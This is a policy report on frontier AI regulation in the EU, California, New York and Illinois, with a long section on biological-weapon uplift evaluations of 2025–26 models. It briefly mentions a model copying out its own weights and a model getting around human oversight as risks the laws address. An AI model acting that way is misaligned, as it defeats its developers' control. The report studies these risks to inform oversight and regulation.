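| 55(1)(d) | Systemic risk | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack |

The Act defines a general-purpose model by qualities such as "significant generality" and sets no numerical threshold. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 added a figure for training compute. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model that took more than 10^23 operations to train, and that can generate language or turn text into images or video, is probably a general-purpose model. This figure is a hundredth of the threshold for systemic risk. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

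The open-source exemption covers models whose weights and architecture anyone can download, use, change and pass on. It does not apply to models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*. The exclusion matters most for Meta, which published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 and reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train it.

Models above the 10^25 threshold are presumed to belong in the upper tier, but a provider may argue in its notification that its model does not. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in that tier, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. It might do so because the model has very many users, or because of "scaffolding", the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. The Commission can also amend the threshold as algorithms and hardware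 improve, without a new vote on the Act.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Since companies can calculate training compute in advance, the Commission should often hear of a model before its training is finished. If a provider does not notify it, the Commission can still classify the model, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*.

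Providers do not need the Commission's permission to release a model. Article 55 does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. It also sets no maximum acceptable level of risk and no deadline in days for reporting an incident (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). The legislators left those details to the Code of Practice.

### How experts wrote the Code of Practice

The AI Office opened the drafting on 30 September 2024 with an online meeting of almost a thousand people from AI companies, universities, civil society and the creative industries. It left the writing of the Code to thirteen independent experts, who led four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk. The chairs of the systemic-risk groups were Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher in Vienna; Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of the field; and Marietje Schaake, a former member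 of the European Parliament. Participants commented on each draft in writing and in meetings, and the large model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs.

The chairs published drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. The drafts differed in substance. For example, the first two would have required every provider of a large model to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, and the third made this optional. That left four risks that providers must assess under the final Code: the three that the American texts also cover, and harmful manipulation.

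The Code was due by 2 May 2025 under Article 56, three months before the duties began. The law firm Arendt's calendar of the Act dates the final version to 10 July, which was 69 days late. Companies then had 23 days to read it, decide whether to sign, and change their procedures. On 1 August, the day before the duties applied, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed that the Code was adequate.

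Companies cited the delay as a reason to postpone the law. The EU AI Champions Initiative, a group of European businesses, asked for a two-year "clock-stop" until the rules were clearer and simpler. According to Prighter's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Commission refused on 4 July 2025, and a spokesperson said the deadlines were set in a legal text. The complaint about clarity was fair that week, because the Code and the Commission's guidelines had not yet been published, but it was a weak reason for a two-year delay, since both came out later that month.

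Signing the Code gives a provider less legal protection than following a European harmonised standard, a technical norm that the EU's standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply with whatever the standard covers. The Code, which fills in until a standard exists, creates no such presumption, as the EU repeated in its amending law of 2026, so the Commission could still find that a signatory had broken the Act. A provider that does not sign must show that it meets the same duties by other adequate means.

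### The safety and security chapter, step by step

The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk. It sets out a procedure for complying with Article 55, from the planning of a model to the years after its release.

The company must have a safety framework in place within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model, and must send the AI Office a copy within five business days of adopting it. For each danger, the framework divides risk into tiers, defined at least partly by what a model can do. It explains which safeguards each tier requires, who in the company is responsible, and when the company expects its models to reach the next tier.

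The company chooses trigger points in advance, such as a certain amount of training compute, and runs lighter tests whenever the model reaches one during development. The tests are meant to catch a dangerous capability before the model is finished.

Before releasing a model, the company does a full assessment of the four specified risks and looks for others the model might create. For each risk, it describes how harm could occur, collects outside evidence, tests the model and estimates the likelihood and severity of the harm. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified.

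The company then compares the results with its risk tiers, leaving a safety margin for what the tests may have missed. If the risk is unacceptable, it must add safeguards and reassess the model, or hold back, restrict or withdraw it. Safeguards can include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use and opening access in stages. The company must also protect the weights against theft by outsiders, employees and any other attackers it expects.

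A company must give the AI Office a model report by the day it releases the model, describing the model, the tests, the safeguards and the reasons for judging the risk acceptable. A company acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim one. The Office does not have to approve the report, so the company can release the model before any official has read it.

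**After release.** The company keeps monitoring the model, and updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models. If the model may have been involved in a serious incident, the company must report within a deadline that depends on the harm:

| Incident | Days to first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 |
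| Death of a person | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 |

Much of this resembles what the leading developers had already promised in their own safety frameworks, which is probably why most of them could accept it. The procedure's weak point is that each company sets its own risk tiers and decides which risks are acceptable. The AI Office can object that a company's limits are too loose, but the Code gives it no common limit to measure them against. The Code did not settle how much help with a pathogen would be too much, a question Anthropic had faced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, seven weeks before the Code appeared.

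### Who signed and who refused

The Commission's first list of signatories, published on 1 August 2025, had about two dozen names. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, as well as small firms that had never trained a model near 10^25 operations. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to prove another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. None of the large Chinese developers was on the list.

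Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Code does add detail, including deadlines of two or five days that are not in Article 55, but Article 55 still applied to Meta. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, notes that under the Commission's guidelines signatories can expect more trust, while other providers can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in greater detail.

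### Three dates and a year of dialogue

The duties, the powers to enforce them and the extension to older models each have their own date, one year apart:

| Date | What begins | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties under Articles 52, 53 and 55 | Models first placed on the EU market on or after that day |
| 2 August 2026 | Powers under Articles 88 to 93, fines under Article 101 | The same models |
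| 2 August 2027 | The same duties, with the powers behind them | Models on the market before 2 August 2025 |

The EU does not always separate duties from enforcement powers in this way. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the largest platforms' duties began in August 2023, and the Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months. Christoph cites this as the closest precedent for the AI Office.

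When the duties began, the AI Office lacked a working scientific panel as well as its powers. Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a blog of the law firm DLA Piper, reported that the Commission was taking applications for the panel until 14 September 2025, six weeks later. Until the panel was working, no independent body could formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model.

The Office spent the year gathering information and holding its compliance dialogues. The Commission had promised that if a signatory did not carry out every commitment at once, the Office would assume good faith and help it comply. By the summer of 2026, the Commission reported that most relevant providers had signed the Code and were implementing it. It did not name any company or describe any shortcoming in its account of the dialogues, so outsiders cannot tell whether a provider changed a test or a safeguard as a result.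 The public learned equally little from the reports that American companies sent to the Commerce Department under Biden's order, but in the EU people could at least compare companies' behavior with a published Code.

The Office also used the year to prepare for its formal powers, which escalate in three steps. It can demand documents under Article 91. If these are insufficient, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, with access to source code and help from independent experts. Finally, it can order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model under Article 93. If the company offers commitments that would deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so even a young company with little revenue can be fined up to €15 million.

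The Commission has said that it still prefers dialogue and will use its enforcement powers where dialogue is not enough. This is a reasonable approach for a small office that needs the companies' cooperation. It also means that the start of enforcement on 2 August 2026 may have changed less in practice than in law.

The extra time for older models creates a problem because developers keep changing their models after release. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as the same model when its provider trains it further. A company that bases a new product on a training run from before August 2025 could therefore try to claim the 2027 deadline. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) advises providers to establish which of their models the rules already cover and to document their reasoning.

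### The 2026 amendment

In November 2025 the Commission proposed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, to simplify the AI Act. The EU acted quickly mainly because the requirements for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and the technical standards and many of the national authorities were not ready. The Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council followed on 29 June. The law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, instead of the usual twenty, which was six days before the high-risk requirements were due to begin.

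The AI Act amendments moved the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. They did not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026). Those duties probably kept their original dates because, unlike the high-risk rules, they had a Code that could stand in for missing standards and a single, existing EU office to enforce them.

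The amendment extended the AI Office's supervision to most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot, and to AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. For these systems, the Office can inspect a company's premises, question its staff and seal its records. The amendment also removed the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity across the EU. The Commission could have used that power to extend the Code to companies that had refused to sign it.

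As a result, the rules for general-purpose models, which the Commission left out of its 2021 proposal, became enforceable 16 months before the high-risk rules at the center of that proposal will apply.

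## Help with biological weapons: what models could do by 2025 and which rules applied

In the ten weeks before the EU's duties began, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model after failing to rule out that it could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Both companies added safeguards, though no law on frontier models required them to. Whether the law was late depends on what these models could do, and the results of written tests are more alarming than those of laboratory trials.

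### A virology test that models passed

In April 2025 SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, published the Virology Capabilities Test. Its questions cover practical problems in virus research, such as why an experiment failed. Each question lists several statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that the test measures knowledge relevant to misuse, not the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

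Expert virologists averaged 22.1%, although they had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of them, even on questions in their own specialties (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*).

Developers had used biology tests mainly for reassurance, reasoning that a model that did worse than experts was unlikely to replace an expert. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, points out that this reasoning no longer holds now that models beat experts on most such tests.

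A high score is much weaker evidence that a model is dangerous than a low score was that a model was safe. If beating experts on virology questions were enough to make a model dangerous, dangerous models would have existed before the alarm about them. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic released in February 2025 under its ordinary safeguards, also beat the expert average. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that even GPT-4o, a May 2024 model, beat the human average of 40% on another set of 350 SecureBio questions. OpenAI had rated GPT-4o's weapons risk as low.

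### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model reaches the company's threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education, such as an undergraduate degree, to obtain, produce or deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic compares this help with what people could do using the tools available in 2023, so the baseline doesn't rise as models improve.

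When a model does badly on most of Anthropic's tests, the company concludes that it lacks the capability, but doing well on them doesn't show that it has crossed the threshold. Showing that is harder and usually takes a trial with people.

For Opus 4, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while other participants also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. In the model's system card, Anthropic reported this trial alongside several tests of the model working alone:

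| Test | Anthropic's line | Result for Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with people | Acceptable risk up to 2.8 times the control group's score; significant added risk from 5 times | 2.53 times |
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules the capability out; above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Expert average of 22.1% | Above the line |
| Questions on biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |

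People with Opus 4 scored 63% on average in the planning trial, against 25% for the control group. Every participant made at least one critical error. The ratio between the two averages was 2.53, on the safe side of Anthropic's lower line of 2.8, but that difference means little with groups this small and a margin of 13 points around each average. The trial also had no realistic chance of reaching the upper line, because even perfect plans would have scored only four times the control group's average.

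The remaining results were mixed. Opus 4 did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7 on the weapons questions. On one of the long tasks, its best attempt exceeded the threshold for ruling the capability in, but Anthropic still described the overall question as open. In June 2025, Ho and Berg asked in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* whether such tests captured the danger of an amateur developing a weapon at all.

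After releasing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided to put its next, most advanced model under stricter safeguards even if it had not established that the model needed them, because it wanted to have the protections ready early and to practice running them. The announcement of 22 May 2025 therefore reflects a cautious policy as well as test results, and a less cautious company with the same results might have announced nothing.

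The main safeguard was separate models that checked requests and answers and blocked a narrow range of material, at first only on biological weapons. Anthropic also used more than 100 measures to protect the model's weights from theft, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems. Vetted organizations could get exemptions from some of the blocking. Anthropic reserved the right to remove the protections if further tests showed that the model did not need them.

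### OpenAI's "High" rating and Google's early warning

OpenAI's framework rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. According to Fortune (2025), this refers to known threats rather than new ones. On 17 July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run software for its user. It was the first product OpenAI treated as High, although the company said it had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition.

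OpenAI based the decision on a trend in its recent models, which were already close to the threshold and slightly better with each release. It reasoned that small improvements could together take a model past the threshold, even if none looked important alone. This is a sensible way to handle gradual change, but it makes the date partly arbitrary, since OpenAI could have applied much the same argument to o3 three months earlier.

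The test results were inconclusive. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, ChatGPT agent scored higher than OpenAI's earlier models but below 42%, the median score of 19 scientists with doctorates. It correctly answered four of ten questions that required extensive literature searches and that o3 usually got wrong, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3.

Seven outside specialists each spent three to five hours with a version of the model without safeguards. They thought it would be particularly useful to graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. It also made mistakes that could set a partly trained person back by months.

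OpenAI did not report a trial in which novices used ChatGPT agent, and its earlier experiment with human participants used GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only Anthropic with such a trial, out of seven developers that also included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI.

Google issued a similar warning with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on 1 August 2025. Google's framework sets an early-warning line below each dangerous-capability threshold. According to the model card, Deep Think had enough technical knowledge to reach the line for weapons assistance, but Google did not conclude that the model had reached the threshold.

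### Novices at a screen and in a laboratory

Two studies from February 2026 tested models from the first half of 2025 with people who had little or no biology experience, and the results were very different.

Zhang and colleagues gave 57 people difficult biology problems to solve on paper or on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some had only the internet, and others could also use several leading models. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, which multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without them, while experts averaged 22.2%.

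The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them, so the novices were not making full use of the models' abilities. The models gave no advantage on a long virology design task in which the researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper removed the need to search the literature, which a model would have helped with.

The laboratory trial was larger, with 153 participants, mostly undergraduates. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned them to work with the internet alone or with the internet and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models included Opus 4 and o3, and the safety classifiers were off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attempted five tasks that together represent the work of making a virus from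 its genetic sequence. They had no instructor or written protocol.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. Specialists had predicted 27%, and experienced forecasters had predicted 12%.

These figures don't show that the models were useless, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with models got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. By combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect on novices in mid-2025, but is compatible with anything from a slightly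 lower chance of success to more than double the chance.

One explanation for the gap between the two studies is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing laboratory work and that text conveys badly. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Novices may also have used the models poorly. For example, 40% of those with models never uploaded a picture of their work for advice.

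*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint project of SecureBio and RAND, reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models and found that bad advice from the models also mattered. For one task, 56 people were originally counted as having chosen suitable materials, a step done entirely at a computer. The notebooks showed that only 29 of them had used a combination and method that could have worked. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of about 21% (12 of 56). Models from 2026 no longer made several of the important mistakes, so the same trial might find a larger effect today, though nobody can know how many of the misled participants would have failed anyway.

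Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, go further and argue that inexperience in the laboratory is too weak a barrier for security policy to rely on. The laboratory trial also provides little evidence about people with more training, because it excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a research review, suggests that users with basic university biology may gain more than novices because they ask better questions and notice more errors. Anthropic's threshold includes such users.

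Trials of this kind are too slow to guide individual releases. The laboratory study took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and companies launched four new frontier models during it. The models it tested were several months old by the time the results appeared. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker written tests are still informative.

### What the 2026 system cards conclude

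By September 2026 Anthropic had judged, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It had earlier treated this as an open question. OpenAI's position had changed less. In August 2026 it treated new versions of two GPT-5.6 models as High for biology and chemistry, using the same wording it had used for ChatGPT agent.

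Anthropic was now uncertain whether its models reached a higher threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapons. A model reaches it if it can do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits such projects. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In the September card, Anthropic again placed the new model below the threshold, with some uncertainty.

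Test scores had also risen. *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview from spring 2026, reports that the model scored 57.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test, more than twice the expert average. In a new planning trial, people using the model averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. None of them produced a complete protocol.

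The capability can therefore be dated to May 2025, when Anthropic could no longer rule it out, or to 2026, when the company affirmed it. If the lag is measured from the September 2026 card, it is negative for both SB 53 and the EU's enforcement powers, meaning that both took effect before the card was published.

### No frontier law applied in May or July 2025

When Anthropic released Opus 4 and OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, Biden's order had been revoked months earlier and SB 53 was still a bill in the California legislature. The EU's duties began 16 days after ChatGPT agent came out and one day after Deep Think did, so those two models and Opus 4 have until August 2027 to comply. GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, had to comply from its release.

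Biden's order would have made little difference to the safeguards even if Trump had kept it, since it could only require reports.

During these months, the company frameworks served in place of a law, but each company set its own threshold, ran or commissioned the tests, interpreted the results and decided whether to release the model.

### Were the frameworks enough?

The companies' frameworks took effect quickly. Anthropic had stricter safeguards running on the day it released Opus 4, 72 days before the first EU duty applied. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI waited for proof that its model was dangerous. The laboratory trial suggests that the danger from complete beginners using models was still modest in mid-2025, so the precautions were probably early. *Risky Business*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, praised OpenAI for rating its model High without definitive evidence and suggested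 that other developers do the same.

Acting early also gives companies time to build safeguards. METR notes that safeguards against weapons assistance probably took teams of engineers months to build, and argues that companies should have them ready before a trial shows they are needed. A law that required action only after such proof would have produced worse results than the frameworks did.

But a framework binds only the company that adopts it, so a careful decision at Anthropic placed no limits on comparable models from other companies. Ordinary safeguards were weak at the time. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of the participants with access to models gave no sign of difficulty bypassing them. Only 11% of participants used Opus 4, so the finding mostly concerns models without the stricter protections.

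The companies could also rewrite their own frameworks. In February 2026, Anthropic adopted a new version of its policy that put less weight on yes-or-no thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to how the company reviews such reports and an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, which the company had found difficult to judge in June. An update can make a threshold stricter or looser.

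Anthropic also loosened a safeguard that month, cutting the number of biology requests blocked on Claude Fable 5 by about 85% (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). It wanted to reduce false alarms that had blocked harmless questions. Anthropic continued to send requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design to Claude Opus 5, even though this made Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology research. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) again described strong biology safeguards on the public model, with wider access for organizations that applied and passed a check.

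The 2026 record shows that Anthropic could change its thresholds and the scope of its blocking within a few months, for reasons that outsiders had to take largely on trust. There is no evidence in it that the company abandoned its protections against known weapons.

Enforcement against individual users was also left to the company. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that might have supported a biological weapon. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, stressed that the company had blocked the conversations voluntarily. The EU could by then enforce providers' duty to reduce systemic risks, so Gounder's statement that there were no legal guardrails overstates the gap. But that duty concerns a provider's safeguards as a whole, and Anthropic decided which conversations to stop.

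## State laws in California, New York and Illinois, signed 2025 and 2026

California's SB 53 made the largest developers' safety frameworks legally binding on 1 January 2026. These developers still write their own frameworks, but they must publish and follow them, and the state can sue those that don't. New York and Illinois have since copied most of this design and added some duties of their own, which start in 2027 and 2028.

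### From the veto to SB 53

After vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, Newsom asked a group of academics to provide the analysis of AI's trajectory that he thought the bill lacked. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. The group released a draft on 18 March 2025. Its reviewers included Yoshua Bengio, who was then helping to write the EU's Code of Practice. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), followed on 17 June, 261 days after the veto.

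In the final version in June, the group wrote that there were more signs of models adding to the weapons risk from novices, and of loss of control, than at the time of the March draft. It also pointed to "concerning capability jumps" in the companies' own reports. Twenty-six days before the final version, Anthropic had announced its stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4.

The report recommended a "trust, but verify" approach, in which companies design their own safety practices but must disclose enough for others to check them. It did not endorse any particular bill.

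Senator Wiener could add these ideas to SB 53, which he had introduced in January 2025 to protect whistleblowers and plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster previously proposed in SB 1047. The state Senate passed the bill on 28 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), before it required developers to publish safety plans. Wiener added that requirement and a duty to report incidents on 9 July, 22 days after the working group reported. In his press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he presented the changes as a way to write developers' voluntary commitments into law.

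The Assembly approved the bill on 12 September. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 29 votes to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after his veto, and it took effect 94 days later.

Lawmakers had narrowed the bill before passing it. The July version protected contractors as well as employees, but the final one protects only some employees. Earlier drafts let the Attorney General update the law's definitions by regulation. As the Future of Privacy Forum explains, the final text only lets the Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature each year, so changing the 10^26 threshold will require another statute. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. The Assembly's privacy committee described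 the bill's approach as "very light-touch".

### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. Most of the law's duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting their affiliates.

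A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, which safeguards it then applies, and how it uses outside evaluators. The framework must also cover the security of unreleased model weights, the handling of incidents, and the risks of using a model inside the company, including the risk that the model gets around human oversight. The law doesn't set the capability thresholds or specify which safeguards are good enough.

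Breaking a promise in the framework is a violation, so each company is held to the standard it wrote. This gives companies a reason to write vaguely, because a precise and demanding framework gives the Attorney General more to enforce. The required list of subjects limits how much a company can leave out, and publication lets outsiders compare companies' promises.

The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company can therefore lawfully loosen its framework as long as it explains why. The rule is meant to expose changes like Anthropic's 2026 revisions to its policy.

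A developer of any size must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give basic facts such as the model's intended uses and the restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card containing this information is enough. Companies may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must keep the unredacted version for five years. As in the EU, nobody has to approve the report before the model is released.

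Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months by default or on another reasonable schedule they set. These summaries are confidential. They matter because a company may use a powerful model internally well before publishing anything about it.

**Incident reports.** A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 15-day report needs little more than the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. The public can also report incidents.

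The state's public records law doesn't apply to these reports. From 1 January 2027, the Office must produce a yearly summary with anonymized totals, and the Attorney General must do the same for reports from whistleblowers. SB 53 therefore did not provide for an official public count of incidents in its first year.

**Whistleblowers.** A frontier developer may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and pass the reports to directors every quarter. In court, once an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a dismissal or other punishment, the company must prove by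 clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the disclosure.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traced this limit to late amendments. "Illusion" is too strong, since SB 53 leaves California's general whistleblower law in place, and other employees can still use it to report violations. But SB 53 does not protect an engineer outside the safety team who reports a danger that breaks no rule.

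Only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, and the penalty clause covers only large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must publish a transparency report and report incidents, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that revenue, compared with a maximum of 3% under the EU's AI Act.

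### What SB 53 left out of the vetoed bill

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Security measures and a safety protocol | No separate duties |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | Not required |
| Release | Banned if the model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger |
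| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees responsible for the risk of safety incidents |
| Operators of computing clusters | Must identify large customers | No duties |

The main provision lost was the ban on release. Under SB 53, a company can publish an alarming risk assessment and release the model the same day if its own framework allows it.

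SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one respect. It lets the Attorney General seek a fine from a large developer that fails to publish its framework, while SB 1047 would have allowed only a court order.

Without the veto, SB 1047's core duties would have begun on 1 January 2025, 141 days before Anthropic's announcement about Opus 4. SB 53 instead took effect 224 days after the announcement. In the extra year, California produced a law that Newsom would sign and a report that tied it to published evidence about real models.

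### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before SB 53 contained any transparency duties. That version of the RAISE Act was much closer to SB 1047. It would have barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It applied to companies that had spent at least $100 million on computing power for training.

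Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after lawmakers agreed to amend it in 2026, as the law firm Cooley recounts in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). She signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It uses much of SB 53's wording, defines large developers by revenue, and cuts the fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York had also considered mandatory audits. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that the audit clause was removed after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry.

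New York's final act is still tougher than California's in a few ways. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and large developers must register with the state and disclose their owners. A company that doesn't file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026).

New York has also created a dedicated regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the office can write its own rules. It can therefore add detail that the legislature left out without waiting for a new statute. California's Office of Emergency Services has much narrower powers under SB 53.

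New York had to build that office quickly. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported the first full-time appointment in September 2026, about three months before the law's effective date. The office opened its registration portal on 10 November (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week later, the state's Attorney General, Letitia James, announced a separate unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). New York should therefore start 2027 with a portal, a rulemaking office and an enforcement team, all very new.

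### Illinois and the first mandatory audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the third state law built on the same template. The law's definition of catastrophic risk matches California's almost word for word. The table compares the three laws, with the lag again counted from 22 May 2025.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
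|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | December 2025; final version 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits 1 January 2028 |
| Lag in days | 224 | 589 | 589; framework and audits 954 |
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | The same | The same |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million | The same | The same |
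| Published framework | Yes | Yes | From 2028 |
| Incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration | No | Yes | Yes |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |

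The 589-day gap overstates how long the big developers went without a state law, because they already had to comply with SB 53. The 2027 changes are mainly the shorter deadline for reporting incidents and the registers of companies. The 954-day gap is a better measure for audits, which no American law on frontier models has required before.

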